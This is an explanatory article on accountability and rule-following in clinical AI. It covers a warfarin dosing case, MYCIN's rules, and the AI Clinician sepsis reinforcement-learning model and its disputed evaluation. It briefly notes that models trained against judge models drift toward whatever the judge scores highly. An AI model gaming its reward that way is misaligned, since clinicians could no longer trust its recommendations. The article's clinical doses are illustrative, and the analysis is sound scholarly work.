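# Accountability and rule-following in AI models used for patient data and treatment decisions

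## What accountability and rules mean for a clinical AI model

Hospitals and clinics use AI models to read patient records, flag patients who are getting worse, and propose diagnoses and treatments. Software that gives clinicians such patient-specific information or recommendations is called clinical decision support. Some of it is narrow statistical predictors, but a growing part is language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Licensing boards, hospital reviews and malpractice courts, among other bodies, already hold people accountable for clinical decisions, and all of them assume that a person or an organisation made the decision. Accountability in clinical AI is the problem of keeping those arrangements working when software does part of the deciding. The engineering side of this problem is rule-following, which means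 getting the software to stay within limits that doctors, regulators or legislators have set.

Warfarin is a drug that keeps blood from clotting. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke and too high a dose causes bleeding, so clinics adjust it using a blood test, the INR, which should be between 2 and 3 for most patients. Suppose an urgent-care clinic prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strongly increases warfarin's effect, to a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. Two days later, when her INR is 1.6, a language model connected to her record proposes raising her weekly warfarin dose by 10 per cent, and a nurse practitioner approves the change. The record does not yet show the antibiotic. Nine days after the change is approved, she is in hospital with a bleed.

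The nurse practitioner must explain the dose to the patient, and perhaps to her licensing board, but can do little more than repeat the rationale printed under the recommendation. The developer can describe how it trained the model but cannot derive this dose from that description. Others can check the decision only if the clinic kept the necessary records. Depending on the country's device and liability law, the clinic's insurer, the developer or the patient may bear the cost of the harm.

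### The parts of accountability

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg et al., 2025) builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The paper adds a principal, the party who gave the actor the power to decide. In medicine the principal is the patient, who rarely questions or punishes the actor herself.

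In this setting, reasons are statements that a colleague could dispute: which finding mattered, which guideline applied, and which alternative the prescriber rejected. A language model can write such statements fluently, but researchers have to test whether the stated reasoning actually produced the answer.

Traceability means having records from which someone can reconstruct the input, the model version, the output and the human action behind a decision. The techniques that Bagave and colleagues collect include a data logger from robotics, modelled on the flight recorder. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that access to the model's internal numbers is neither necessary nor much use to a clinician, and that oversight requires the evidence behind a recommendation, the basis on which the system generated it, and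 documentation of the system's limits and intended use. In the warfarin case, a reviewer with a good log could find within minutes that the antibiotic was missing from the input, but could not tell from the log who was responsible for noticing.

Xu and colleagues distinguish the clinician's professional duty to verify and document, the ethical duty to be open with patients about the use of AI, the institution's duty to select and supervise its systems, the compliance duties of providers and deployers, and legal liability after the event. They also separate control (the ability to intervene on a particular output), oversight (the arrangements by which people govern the system) and final decision authority (formal responsibility for the clinical decision). The nurse practitioner had control, since she could have refused the dose, and she formally had final authority. Real human oversight means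 review by a person with the authority and the means to reject or change the output. Whether the clinic had arranged this depends on factors such as how much time she had and whether she could see the pharmacy's records. Xu and colleagues read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as placing duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, rather than leaving oversight to her alone. Providers must design for effective oversight, and deployers must assign it to competent, authorised people with adequate resources.

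Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A sanction is a penalty, such as a fine, a suspended licence or a product's removal from the market. Either can occur without the other. For example, an insurer can compensate a patient without anyone being penalised, and a board can discipline a doctor whose carelessness hurt nobody.

Accountability gets harder when many organisations contribute to one decision, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. Bagave and colleagues count two or three institutions behind a typical system (those who collect the data, those who build the model, and the hospital that uses it). Each has its own overseer, and no body oversees the whole process. Oversight is also divided in the United States, where Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, find that different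 parts of hospital AI fall under the Food and Drug Administration, the office that certifies health-record software, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the federal privacy statute and the Federal Trade Commission. They list unclear accountability as one of four gaps in the system.

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at one National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, yet they relied on the software's output and wondered who would be liable if it malfunctioned. Interviews with 40 people at one trust are little evidence of how a court would decide, but they suggest that staff are using the software without a settled answer.

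### Whether anyone is left to answer

Most authors reject the idea that the model itself can be the accountable actor. Bagave and colleagues cite F. Karimov, who argues that human oversight is necessary because nobody can hold an algorithm accountable. They also cite A. Chan and co-authors, who accept that AI systems are gaining agency but still place moral responsibility with the human developers. The reason is that a model has no licence, savings, reputation or liberty to lose. Retraining may make it less likely to repeat a mistake, but that is a repair, like recalibrating an infusion pump.

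In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be no human who can fairly be held responsible for some of what a learning machine does. He reasoned that we can fairly hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could foresee and control it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine meets both conditions. But a learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, in ways that its makers cannot predict in detail and its operators cannot steer. He concluded that nobody has enough control over some of its actions, so society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can justly blame no one. Bagave and colleagues report the same two conditions in medicine, as a control condition and an epistemic condition (understanding the decision and its consequences).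 They cite C. Ewuoso's conclusion that clinicians who rely on an opaque model cannot be completely accountable for the result.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He holds that moral responsibility is a flexible process that includes practices other than blame for a foreseen outcome, and that it can extend to new technological entities. The ordinary logic of negligence offers a simpler reply. Anyone at the clinic could foresee that a model working from an incomplete medication list will sometimes propose a dangerous dose, even though nobody there could foresee this dose for this woman. The clinic also chose to use the model without a check on outside prescriptions, and that choice was within its control.

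The main question is whether control over deployment counts as control over the outcome. For the warfarin bleed it almost does, because the interaction is standard textbook knowledge. Matthias's argument is stronger when a model fails in a way that no reasonable testing would have revealed. Even then, the gap concerns blame, since a legislature can settle liability by making the developer or the hospital pay regardless of fault.

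Bagave and colleagues prefer that developers and clinicians share accountability for the final decision. They admit that their framework has no empirical grounding yet and that they haven't settled how much accountability each party should bear. The second gap is serious, because each party can more easily pass responsibility to the other when their shares are unspecified.

A minority would attach duties to the AI itself. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, for the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In the United States, the Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify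 as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved, cleared or authorised it. Insurance solves the problem of paying for damage, and a licence gives a regulator something to revoke. But the company's owners would feel the revocation, and its engineers and clinicians would have to explain the dose, so both schemes still make people accountable, though less directly.

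### How a language model is trained

Asking a language model to follow a rule is different from asking a programmer to write one, because of how developers make these models. A model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it, including medical textbooks and forum posts about warfarin. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, word fragments). A training program compares these with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. The weights are only numbers, so they contain no line that reads "check for interactions".

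Fine-tuning is further training of this existing model on chosen examples, such as a few thousand clinical questions with physicians' answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts of its own, without an example answer to learn from. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from comparison with a known correct result or from human raters, but it often comes from a judge model, a second language model that scores the attempts against written criteria. Judge models make it practical to score huge numbers of answers, but their errors can carry over to the first model, because training pushes it towards whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not a physician would agree.

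Each of these training stages changes how likely the model is to behave in a given way. A trained behaviour therefore appears at some rate, which testers can estimate for the kinds of cases they try.

### Five places to put a rule

This rule would have helped the warfarin patient: after a patient starts trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, do not raise the warfarin dose without a new INR. An organisation could put this rule in any of five places.

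In conventional program code, a rule is an "if" statement. Anyone who knows the programming language can read it, and a programmer can change it by editing a line. The computer will execute the rule whenever its conditions match, but if the rule checks for an antibiotic that is missing from the record, the conditions never match and the rule does not run.

A developer could instead put the rule into the training data or the reward, by fine-tuning on cases where the right answer is to repeat the test or by deducting points for answers that skip it. People can read the examples and scoring criteria, but they can't read the rule in the trained model itself. Changing the rule takes another round of training, which may disturb other behaviour, and developers can measure how often the model complies but can't guarantee that it will. But a trained disposition may carry over to a related antibiotic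 that nobody listed, which an "if" statement never does.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployed model receives before the user's message, with no change to its weights. A rule in the system prompt is written in ordinary English and takes a minute to rewrite, although companies do not always let outsiders see it. The model will usually follow the rule, but a long conversation or a conflicting instruction can make it less likely to do so, so a system prompt does not guarantee compliance either.

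A separate output check examines the finished recommendation. Ordinary code can do this by comparing a proposed order with the medication list. Such a check is as legible and strict as any other code, but it needs the drug and dose in a fixed format and catches only the problems its programmers listed. A judge model can handle free text, but its verdicts are again only probably right. A pharmacist who reviews each order is also an output check.

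Law and contract come last. Statutes are public, and a contract can be read at least by its parties. Legislatures change statutes slowly, while the parties to a contract can change it when they agree. Neither law nor contract can stop a wrong dose from reaching a patient, but unlike the four technical places, they can determine which person or company must answer for it.

### MYCIN, a system made of readable rules

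In the 1970s a team at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis. Nearly all its medical judgment was coded as about 500 separate rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints RULE036: if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. The conclusion is written in the LISP programming language as `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY BACTEROIDES TALLY .6)`, and the program could translate any such line into English for a doctor.

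MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It retrieved every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal and took each unknown premise as a new goal. It prompted the doctor for an answer only when no rule could supply one. This made its explanations exact and easy to produce. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists three facts already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and displays RULE037, under which these facts, together with an infection that did not begin in hospital, are strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) for the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY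 again displays the next rule up the chain. Typing HOW traces down the chain to the rule, or the doctor's earlier answer, that established a fact.

These replies came from a log of the computation itself, which recorded every goal, every rule the program had tried and, for a failed rule, the reason it failed. The team also stored each rule's author, date, justification and literature references. In principle, one could trace a recommended drug back to the specialist whose opinion lay behind it. But Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, which describes the program as of 1975, gives different premises for RULE037. That version requires an organism that grows in oxygen and does not mention hospitals. A log that recorded rule numbers but not the program version would point an investigator to the wrong text.

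The numbers attached to the rules, called certainty factors, ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, the program combined them, in either order, as X + Y(1 − X). If RULE036 gives 0.6 for *Bacteroides* and another rule gives 0.5, the second rule closes half of the remaining distance to certainty, so the combined strength is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

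The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it could still go wrong. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the team's book about the project, explains that the early version totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, and the program ignored any hypothesis below 0.2. After the team changed the formula in about 1977, the same evidence came to 0.99. Each rule was legible and, as far as anyone knew, medically sound, but the original formula combined them badly.

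The meaning of a certainty factor was also less clear than it seemed. Rule writers gave *Pseudomonas* in burned patients extra weight because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics, so its certainty factor mixed how likely the organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss. A later analysis, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors*, shows that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them.

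A few of MYCIN's rules were absolute. RULE145, with certainty 1, excluded five antibiotics, including vancomycin, from consideration in meningitis. The computer would apply that exclusion every time, which is desirable in a hard rule but dangerous when medical advice changes. By 2004, the Infectious Diseases Society of America was recommending vancomycin, together with a second drug, as initial treatment for most patients with suspected bacterial meningitis. The rules also didn't cover everything. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered amniotic fluid as the source of a male patient's culture, and the program accepted it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, says that no one could prove MYCIN's conclusions correct because "the heuristics carry no guarantees".

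*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports a blinded comparison of MYCIN with human prescribers, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged the 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

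| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Five specialists, average | 55.5% (range 42.5–62.5%) | 4.4 (range 3–5) |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN, three of the specialists and the doctors who had treated the patients never failed to cover a treatable organism, though those doctors often gave two or three drugs where one or none would have done. The study had only ten cases, and the statistically significant difference that Yu and colleagues report is across all ten prescribers, including the student, so it is stronger evidence that MYCIN was as good as the specialists than that it was better. The more lasting finding may be how little the experts agreed, since they judged the Stanford specialists' prescriptions unacceptable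 over 40 per cent of the time. A forum deciding whether a model's advice was wrong has to allow for disagreement on that scale.

MYCIN never entered routine use. The team planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, and retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives mostly practical reasons. The program ran only on expensive research computers and covered too few diseases to justify buying one. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, some of them already stored on other machines in the same building, and doctors found it easier to telephone a specialist. Physicians at a teaching hospital either did not need the help or did not want it. A survey had confirmed the team's belief that doctors would not accept advice without an explanation, partly because a doctor who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent. MYCIN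 could partly explain its advice by showing which rule it had applied, but it could not explain why the rule was true. Because it was never used on a ward, no board or court had to decide who was accountable for its advice.

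## A sepsis treatment model that learned from patient survival

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. When sepsis lowers blood pressure too far, intensive care doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either leaves the organs short of blood. Too much fluid can damage organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, reports that over 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital. Doctors have traditionally given fluid until it stops helping, then added vasopressors to keep the mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. The article reports continuing debate over the target and the balance between the two treatments.

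A system like MYCIN needs experts who can state its rules, but experts disagree about the right doses for sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to derive the doses from records of what happened to earlier patients. Their system, the AI Clinician, proposes treatment, whereas the Epic sepsis predictor, a later case, only flags patients at risk.

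### From patient records to a table of doses

The team trained the system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a Boston teaching hospital. They used up to 72 hours of data per patient from around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour blocks, each with 48 variables such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs received. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar readings, called states, so a patient is in exactly one state at any time. Discharge and death are two further states.

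Each possible treatment combines a vasopressor dose with a fluid dose. Both have five levels: none, and four that divide the doses doctors had given into quarters. The dividing lines are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors, and 50, 180 and 530 millilitres per four hours for fluid. This gives 25 combinations, called actions.

For every state and action, the program counted how often patients moved on to each other state. A patient who survived 90 days earned a reward of +100 at the end of the record, and one who died earned −100. Nothing in between earned anything. From these counts and rewards the program worked out the long-run value of each action:

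$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the share of patients who moved to state $s'$ after receiving action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s')$ is the reward on arrival, which is zero except at the end. The discount $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes a reward count slightly less for each step it is delayed. The result, called a policy, is a table of the highest-valued action for each of the 750 states. The program learned entirely from stored records, without treating anyone.

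The table contains no rule to treat low blood pressure, and the team never supplied one. If the records suggest that patients in some state do better without vasopressors, the table recommends none, whatever their blood pressure. The team's only restriction was to exclude transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training records, which confined the model to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. This removes unusual doses, but a dangerous dose remains available if doctors commonly give it.

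In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) make a serious argument for training medical AI on real treatment outcomes. They object that developers rely mostly on publications, guidelines and expert opinion, which often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They also want the models to eventually help write the guidelines. Sepsis suits the argument well because existing guidelines leave much of the dosing open. But learning from outcomes requires working out from records which treatment caused which outcome, and the AI Clinician is weakest at this.

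### Estimating the policy's value from past records

The team built 500 versions of the model from different random selections of the Boston data and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the model's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Because the second database did not record 90-day survival, the team used survival to hospital discharge as the reward there.

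These values convert roughly into death rates. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives the approximation $V\approx\gamma^{T}(100-200m)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $T$ the number of steps in a stay and $m$ the mortality. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent that the hospitals recorded. The model's 84.5 corresponds to between 1 and 2 per cent. Even with no discount, it would correspond to under 8 per cent, so the policy would have prevented more than half of the deaths by changing how doctors used two treatments that every patient could already receive. The AI Clinician paper notes that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had uniformly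 failed. A flaw in the estimate is more likely than an improvement that large.

The estimate comes from a method called importance sampling, which reweights old patients according to how closely their treatment matched the new policy. In its weighted form, slightly simplified, it is

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_iR_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $R_i$ is patient $i$'s reward, $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment given at step $t$, and $\mu$ is the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy always picks one action, a single different dose makes the whole product zero and the patient drops out. The team softened this by pretending that the model followed its own advice 99 per cent of the time and chose something else 1 per cent of the time. With that 1 per cent spread evenly over the other 24 actions,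 one mismatched block still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal.

Matches over a whole stay are rare. In the test hospitals, patients received close to the suggested amount of fluid about 36 per cent of the time. If each block were independent, fewer than one patient in a million would match for 14 blocks in a row. Some full matches occur because treatment decisions are not independent, since a stable patient may need no drugs for days. These matches come disproportionately from short and simple stays.

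Gottesman and colleagues measured the effect on a similar sepsis model, also with 750 states. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight, and those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice gave only 167 patients a non-zero weight. These figures are for a policy without the 1 per cent softening. Softening includes more patients in the sum, but most of them have almost no influence on the result. Three of the AI Clinician's authors, including Komorowski, also co-wrote that paper, which appeared months before their own.

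As a more intuitive check, the AI Clinician paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the model's. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that this pattern is weak evidence that a policy is good. They plotted mortality against the difference between the doses patients received and the doses a policy recommended, using one policy that chose doses at random and another that never treated anybody. Both produced the same U-shaped curve, with mortality lowest where the difference was zero. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most dose levels lie close to zero on the scale of the graph, so almost any policy seems to do best when doctors agree with it.

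The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a simpler clustering with 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* likewise finds that learned sepsis policies can change significantly with the input variables, the length of the time blocks, the reward or the random seed. Two equally careful teams could therefore recommend different doses for the same patient, and the doctor would have no agreed way to tell which was right.

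### The published dispute

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the original team had also scored a policy of giving no drugs to anyone, and that in most of the 500 versions this policy scored higher than the doctors. They concluded that something was wrong with the model or the scoring. They added that a policy could avoid a low score by differing from the doctors in hard cases, since those patients would then barely count towards it.

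In reply, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, explained that the no-drug estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that their own policy did not benefit in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, and a bias towards healthy patients would have led it to recommend nothing. This does not follow, because the doses came from the table of transitions. The team used importance sampling only to choose among the 500 versions and to score the chosen one, so a bias in the scoring need not appear in the doses.

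Jeter and colleagues make a related mistake when they blame importance sampling for the model's tendency to withhold treatment from very sick patients. Gottesman and colleagues, who saw the same tendency in their own model, explain it better by pointing to the lack of untreated patients for comparison. Almost all of the sickest patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway, so the algorithm rates a treatment that doctors rarely try above one with poor recorded outcomes.

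In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues concede that little can be inferred from the hard cases, where the two policies differ, whichever policy was right. They also offer as evidence of safety that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors chose it at most 5 per cent of the time.

Jeter and colleagues had also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 patients and one-hour blocks, and reported a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch while their version recommended no treatment. The original developers fairly replied that this was a different model and a single hand-picked patient. They also defended their choice of reward persuasively. Jeter and colleagues wanted the model to get some credit for restoring blood pressure, but randomised trials had found no difference in mortality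 between blood-pressure targets, and treatments that improve short-term readings can worsen survival. The drawback of rewarding only survival is that the model gets a single score, at the end, for more than a dozen decisions.

In the reply, the authors also describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses to patients directly, and accept that their ranking of influential variables does not explain the advice for an individual patient. A hospital could trace any recommendation exactly by looking up the patient's state in the table. But a doctor who had followed it could tell the family only that the dose came out best in the calculation for patients with similar readings.

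### Three ways to add a rule

Suppose doctors decide that some doses are unacceptable in some states. Let $F(s)$ be the set of forbidden actions in state $s$, and let $c(s,a)$ equal 1 if $a \in F(s)$ and 0 otherwise.

The simplest method is a ban. The program removes the forbidden actions and picks the best of what remains:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\notin F(s)}Q(s,a)$$

A second method leaves every action available and subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model chooses a forbidden one:

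$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a)$$

The third sets a limit $d$ on the expected number of violations per patient and maximises the ordinary reward within it:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t c_t\Bigr]\le d$$

Training programs often solve this last problem with an adjustable penalty, which they raise while violations exceed the limit and lower while violations are below it.

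If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, moving one patient from death to survival raises the reward by 200. If the model estimates that a forbidden dose raises survival by 3 percentage points, the expected gain (ignoring the discount) is 0.03 × 200 = 6. A penalty of 5 leaves a net gain of 1, so the model still recommends the dose. A penalty of 7 would prevent that only until retraining on new data raised the estimated benefit to 4 percentage points, a gain of 8, whereas a ban would rule out the dose whatever the estimate.

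Suppose this choice arises for 50 patients in every 1,000. All 50 receive the forbidden dose under the penalty of 5, none do under the ban, and 10 do under a limit of 0.01 violations per patient. If the model's inputs are the same for all 50, the best policy within the limit chooses those 10 at random, which would be hard to defend to their families. The limit is also an average, so a policy can meet it even if every violation affects the same kind of patient.

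The choice between the methods depends partly on how far doctors trust the estimated benefit. A penalty of 5 means accepting the forbidden dose whenever the estimated gain in survival exceeds 2.5 percentage points. This would be reasonable if the estimates were good, but in sepsis they come from the same records that made withholding treatment look better than giving it. A ban can be too strict, because it allows no exception that its writers forgot to include. It also depends on the data the model receives. If blood pressure collapses and recovers within one four-hour block, the average for the block may look normal and the ban will not apply.

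### Retraining with a penalty for hazardous doses

Three of the original authors later worked with safety engineers to put such rules into the AI Clinician. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, which covered giving too much or too little of each treatment. They then counted how often the doctors in the Boston records had created each hazard.

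| Hazardous choice | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Pressure 55 mmHg or less, and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
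| Fluid above 240 mL/hour | Pressure 75 mmHg or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated, and high central venous pressure | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

These rules are short enough for any intensive-care doctor to read and dispute. The team built them into the reward as a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, after finding by trial and error that the policy changed only with a penalty of about that size.

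The doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079, and the retrained version at 18,929. Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained version was 12 per cent less likely than the doctors to choose a hazardous dose. Compared with the original model, the penalty reduced hazardous recommendations by 1,150, or under 6 per cent.

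That is a small effect for such a large penalty. On the original scale, 30 points corresponds to 15 percentage points of survival, and few doctors would expect that much benefit from leaving a blood pressure of 50 untreated. The model's estimates may be wrong by that much. Averaging may also have diluted the penalty. If only one patient in ten within a state has a pressure below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment in that state is 3 points instead of 30. Checking each patient's blood pressure and proposed dose would have brought the count to zero.

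Zero might not be the right number, however. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases, and did so more often when the patient was otherwise fairly well, which suggests that some of these choices were deliberate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably include dying patients for whom treatment had stopped. They also mention patients with a brain haemorrhage, in whom doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. A ban based only on blood pressure and dose would also forbid deliberate choices like these.

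The study's estimates of overall value are harder to accept. They are 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still runs from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 means that almost no patients die and a value of 0 means that half do, but 90-day mortality in the original Boston group was 18.9 per cent. Festor and colleagues' conclusion that the safety rules reduced performance only slightly depends on these estimates, although their counts of hazardous doses do not.

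### The vasopressin study and later work

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision. Each hour, the model chose only whether to start vasopressin, which doctors sometimes add when norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, is not enough. The team trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

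In those hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31 per cent of patients. The model would have started it in 87 per cent, generally earlier and when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When the doctors' decision matched the model's, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The outside data are much broader than in most such studies, and the team ran tests designed to expose false findings, but rare matches remain a problem. The model would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of patients, and only 31 per cent received it. At least 56 per cent therefore never received a drug that the model would have given them, and their records cannot show what would have happened if they had. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a critical-care review site, reports the team's calculation that an unrecorded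 factor could account for the whole benefit if it raised both the chance of matching the model and the chance of survival by 46 per cent. Such a factor would not be extreme in intensive care, and the data did not capture the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

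According to The Bottom Line, the model's reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each hour survived, 3 for an improvement in a standard organ-failure score, and 1 each for better lactate, better blood pressure and less norepinephrine. Counting only death and hours, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24, and so does one who dies there after 44 hours. The weights give these outcomes the same score, which no doctor would endorse as a written rule. When the team gave the non-mortality parts equal weight, the model no longer found a policy that scored better than the doctors. The training method could also select, without any penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, so this model lacked even the AI Clinician's restriction to familiar treatments.

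The Bottom Line nevertheless favours a bedside trial, with a person checking that no decision is dangerous. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally. Researchers still evaluate newer models on past records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) scores language models' sepsis treatment using the records of 500 test patients from MIMIC-III and a separate group of 571 from a Beijing hospital. It uses two estimation methods that fail in different ways, and treats results as more reliable when the two agree. This is an improvement on a single estimate, though both methods still depend on what doctors did and recorded.

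Other researchers have studied the doctors who receive the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the effect of the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) places critical-care physicians' choices on a grid of two treatments, where experts scored the quality of each combination. It separates the plans that the AI mentioned from adjacent plans and from all others. The adjacent plans are a problem for traceability. If a doctor moves partway towards the model's dose, a log that records only acceptance or rejection will show a rejection, even though the advice changed what the patient received.

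## Clinical guidelines turned into training rewards

The AI Clinician learned doses from records of which patients survived. For many other decisions, doctors have already agreed on rules and published them as clinical practice guidelines, which recommend how to diagnose or treat a condition. A typical recommendation gives an action to take for a certain kind of patient who meets a few criteria. In 2026 two research teams used this structure to train language models. One turned recommendations into small programs that grade the model's answers. The other rewarded the steps the model writes on the way to an answer as well as the answer itself.

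### From a recommendation to a program

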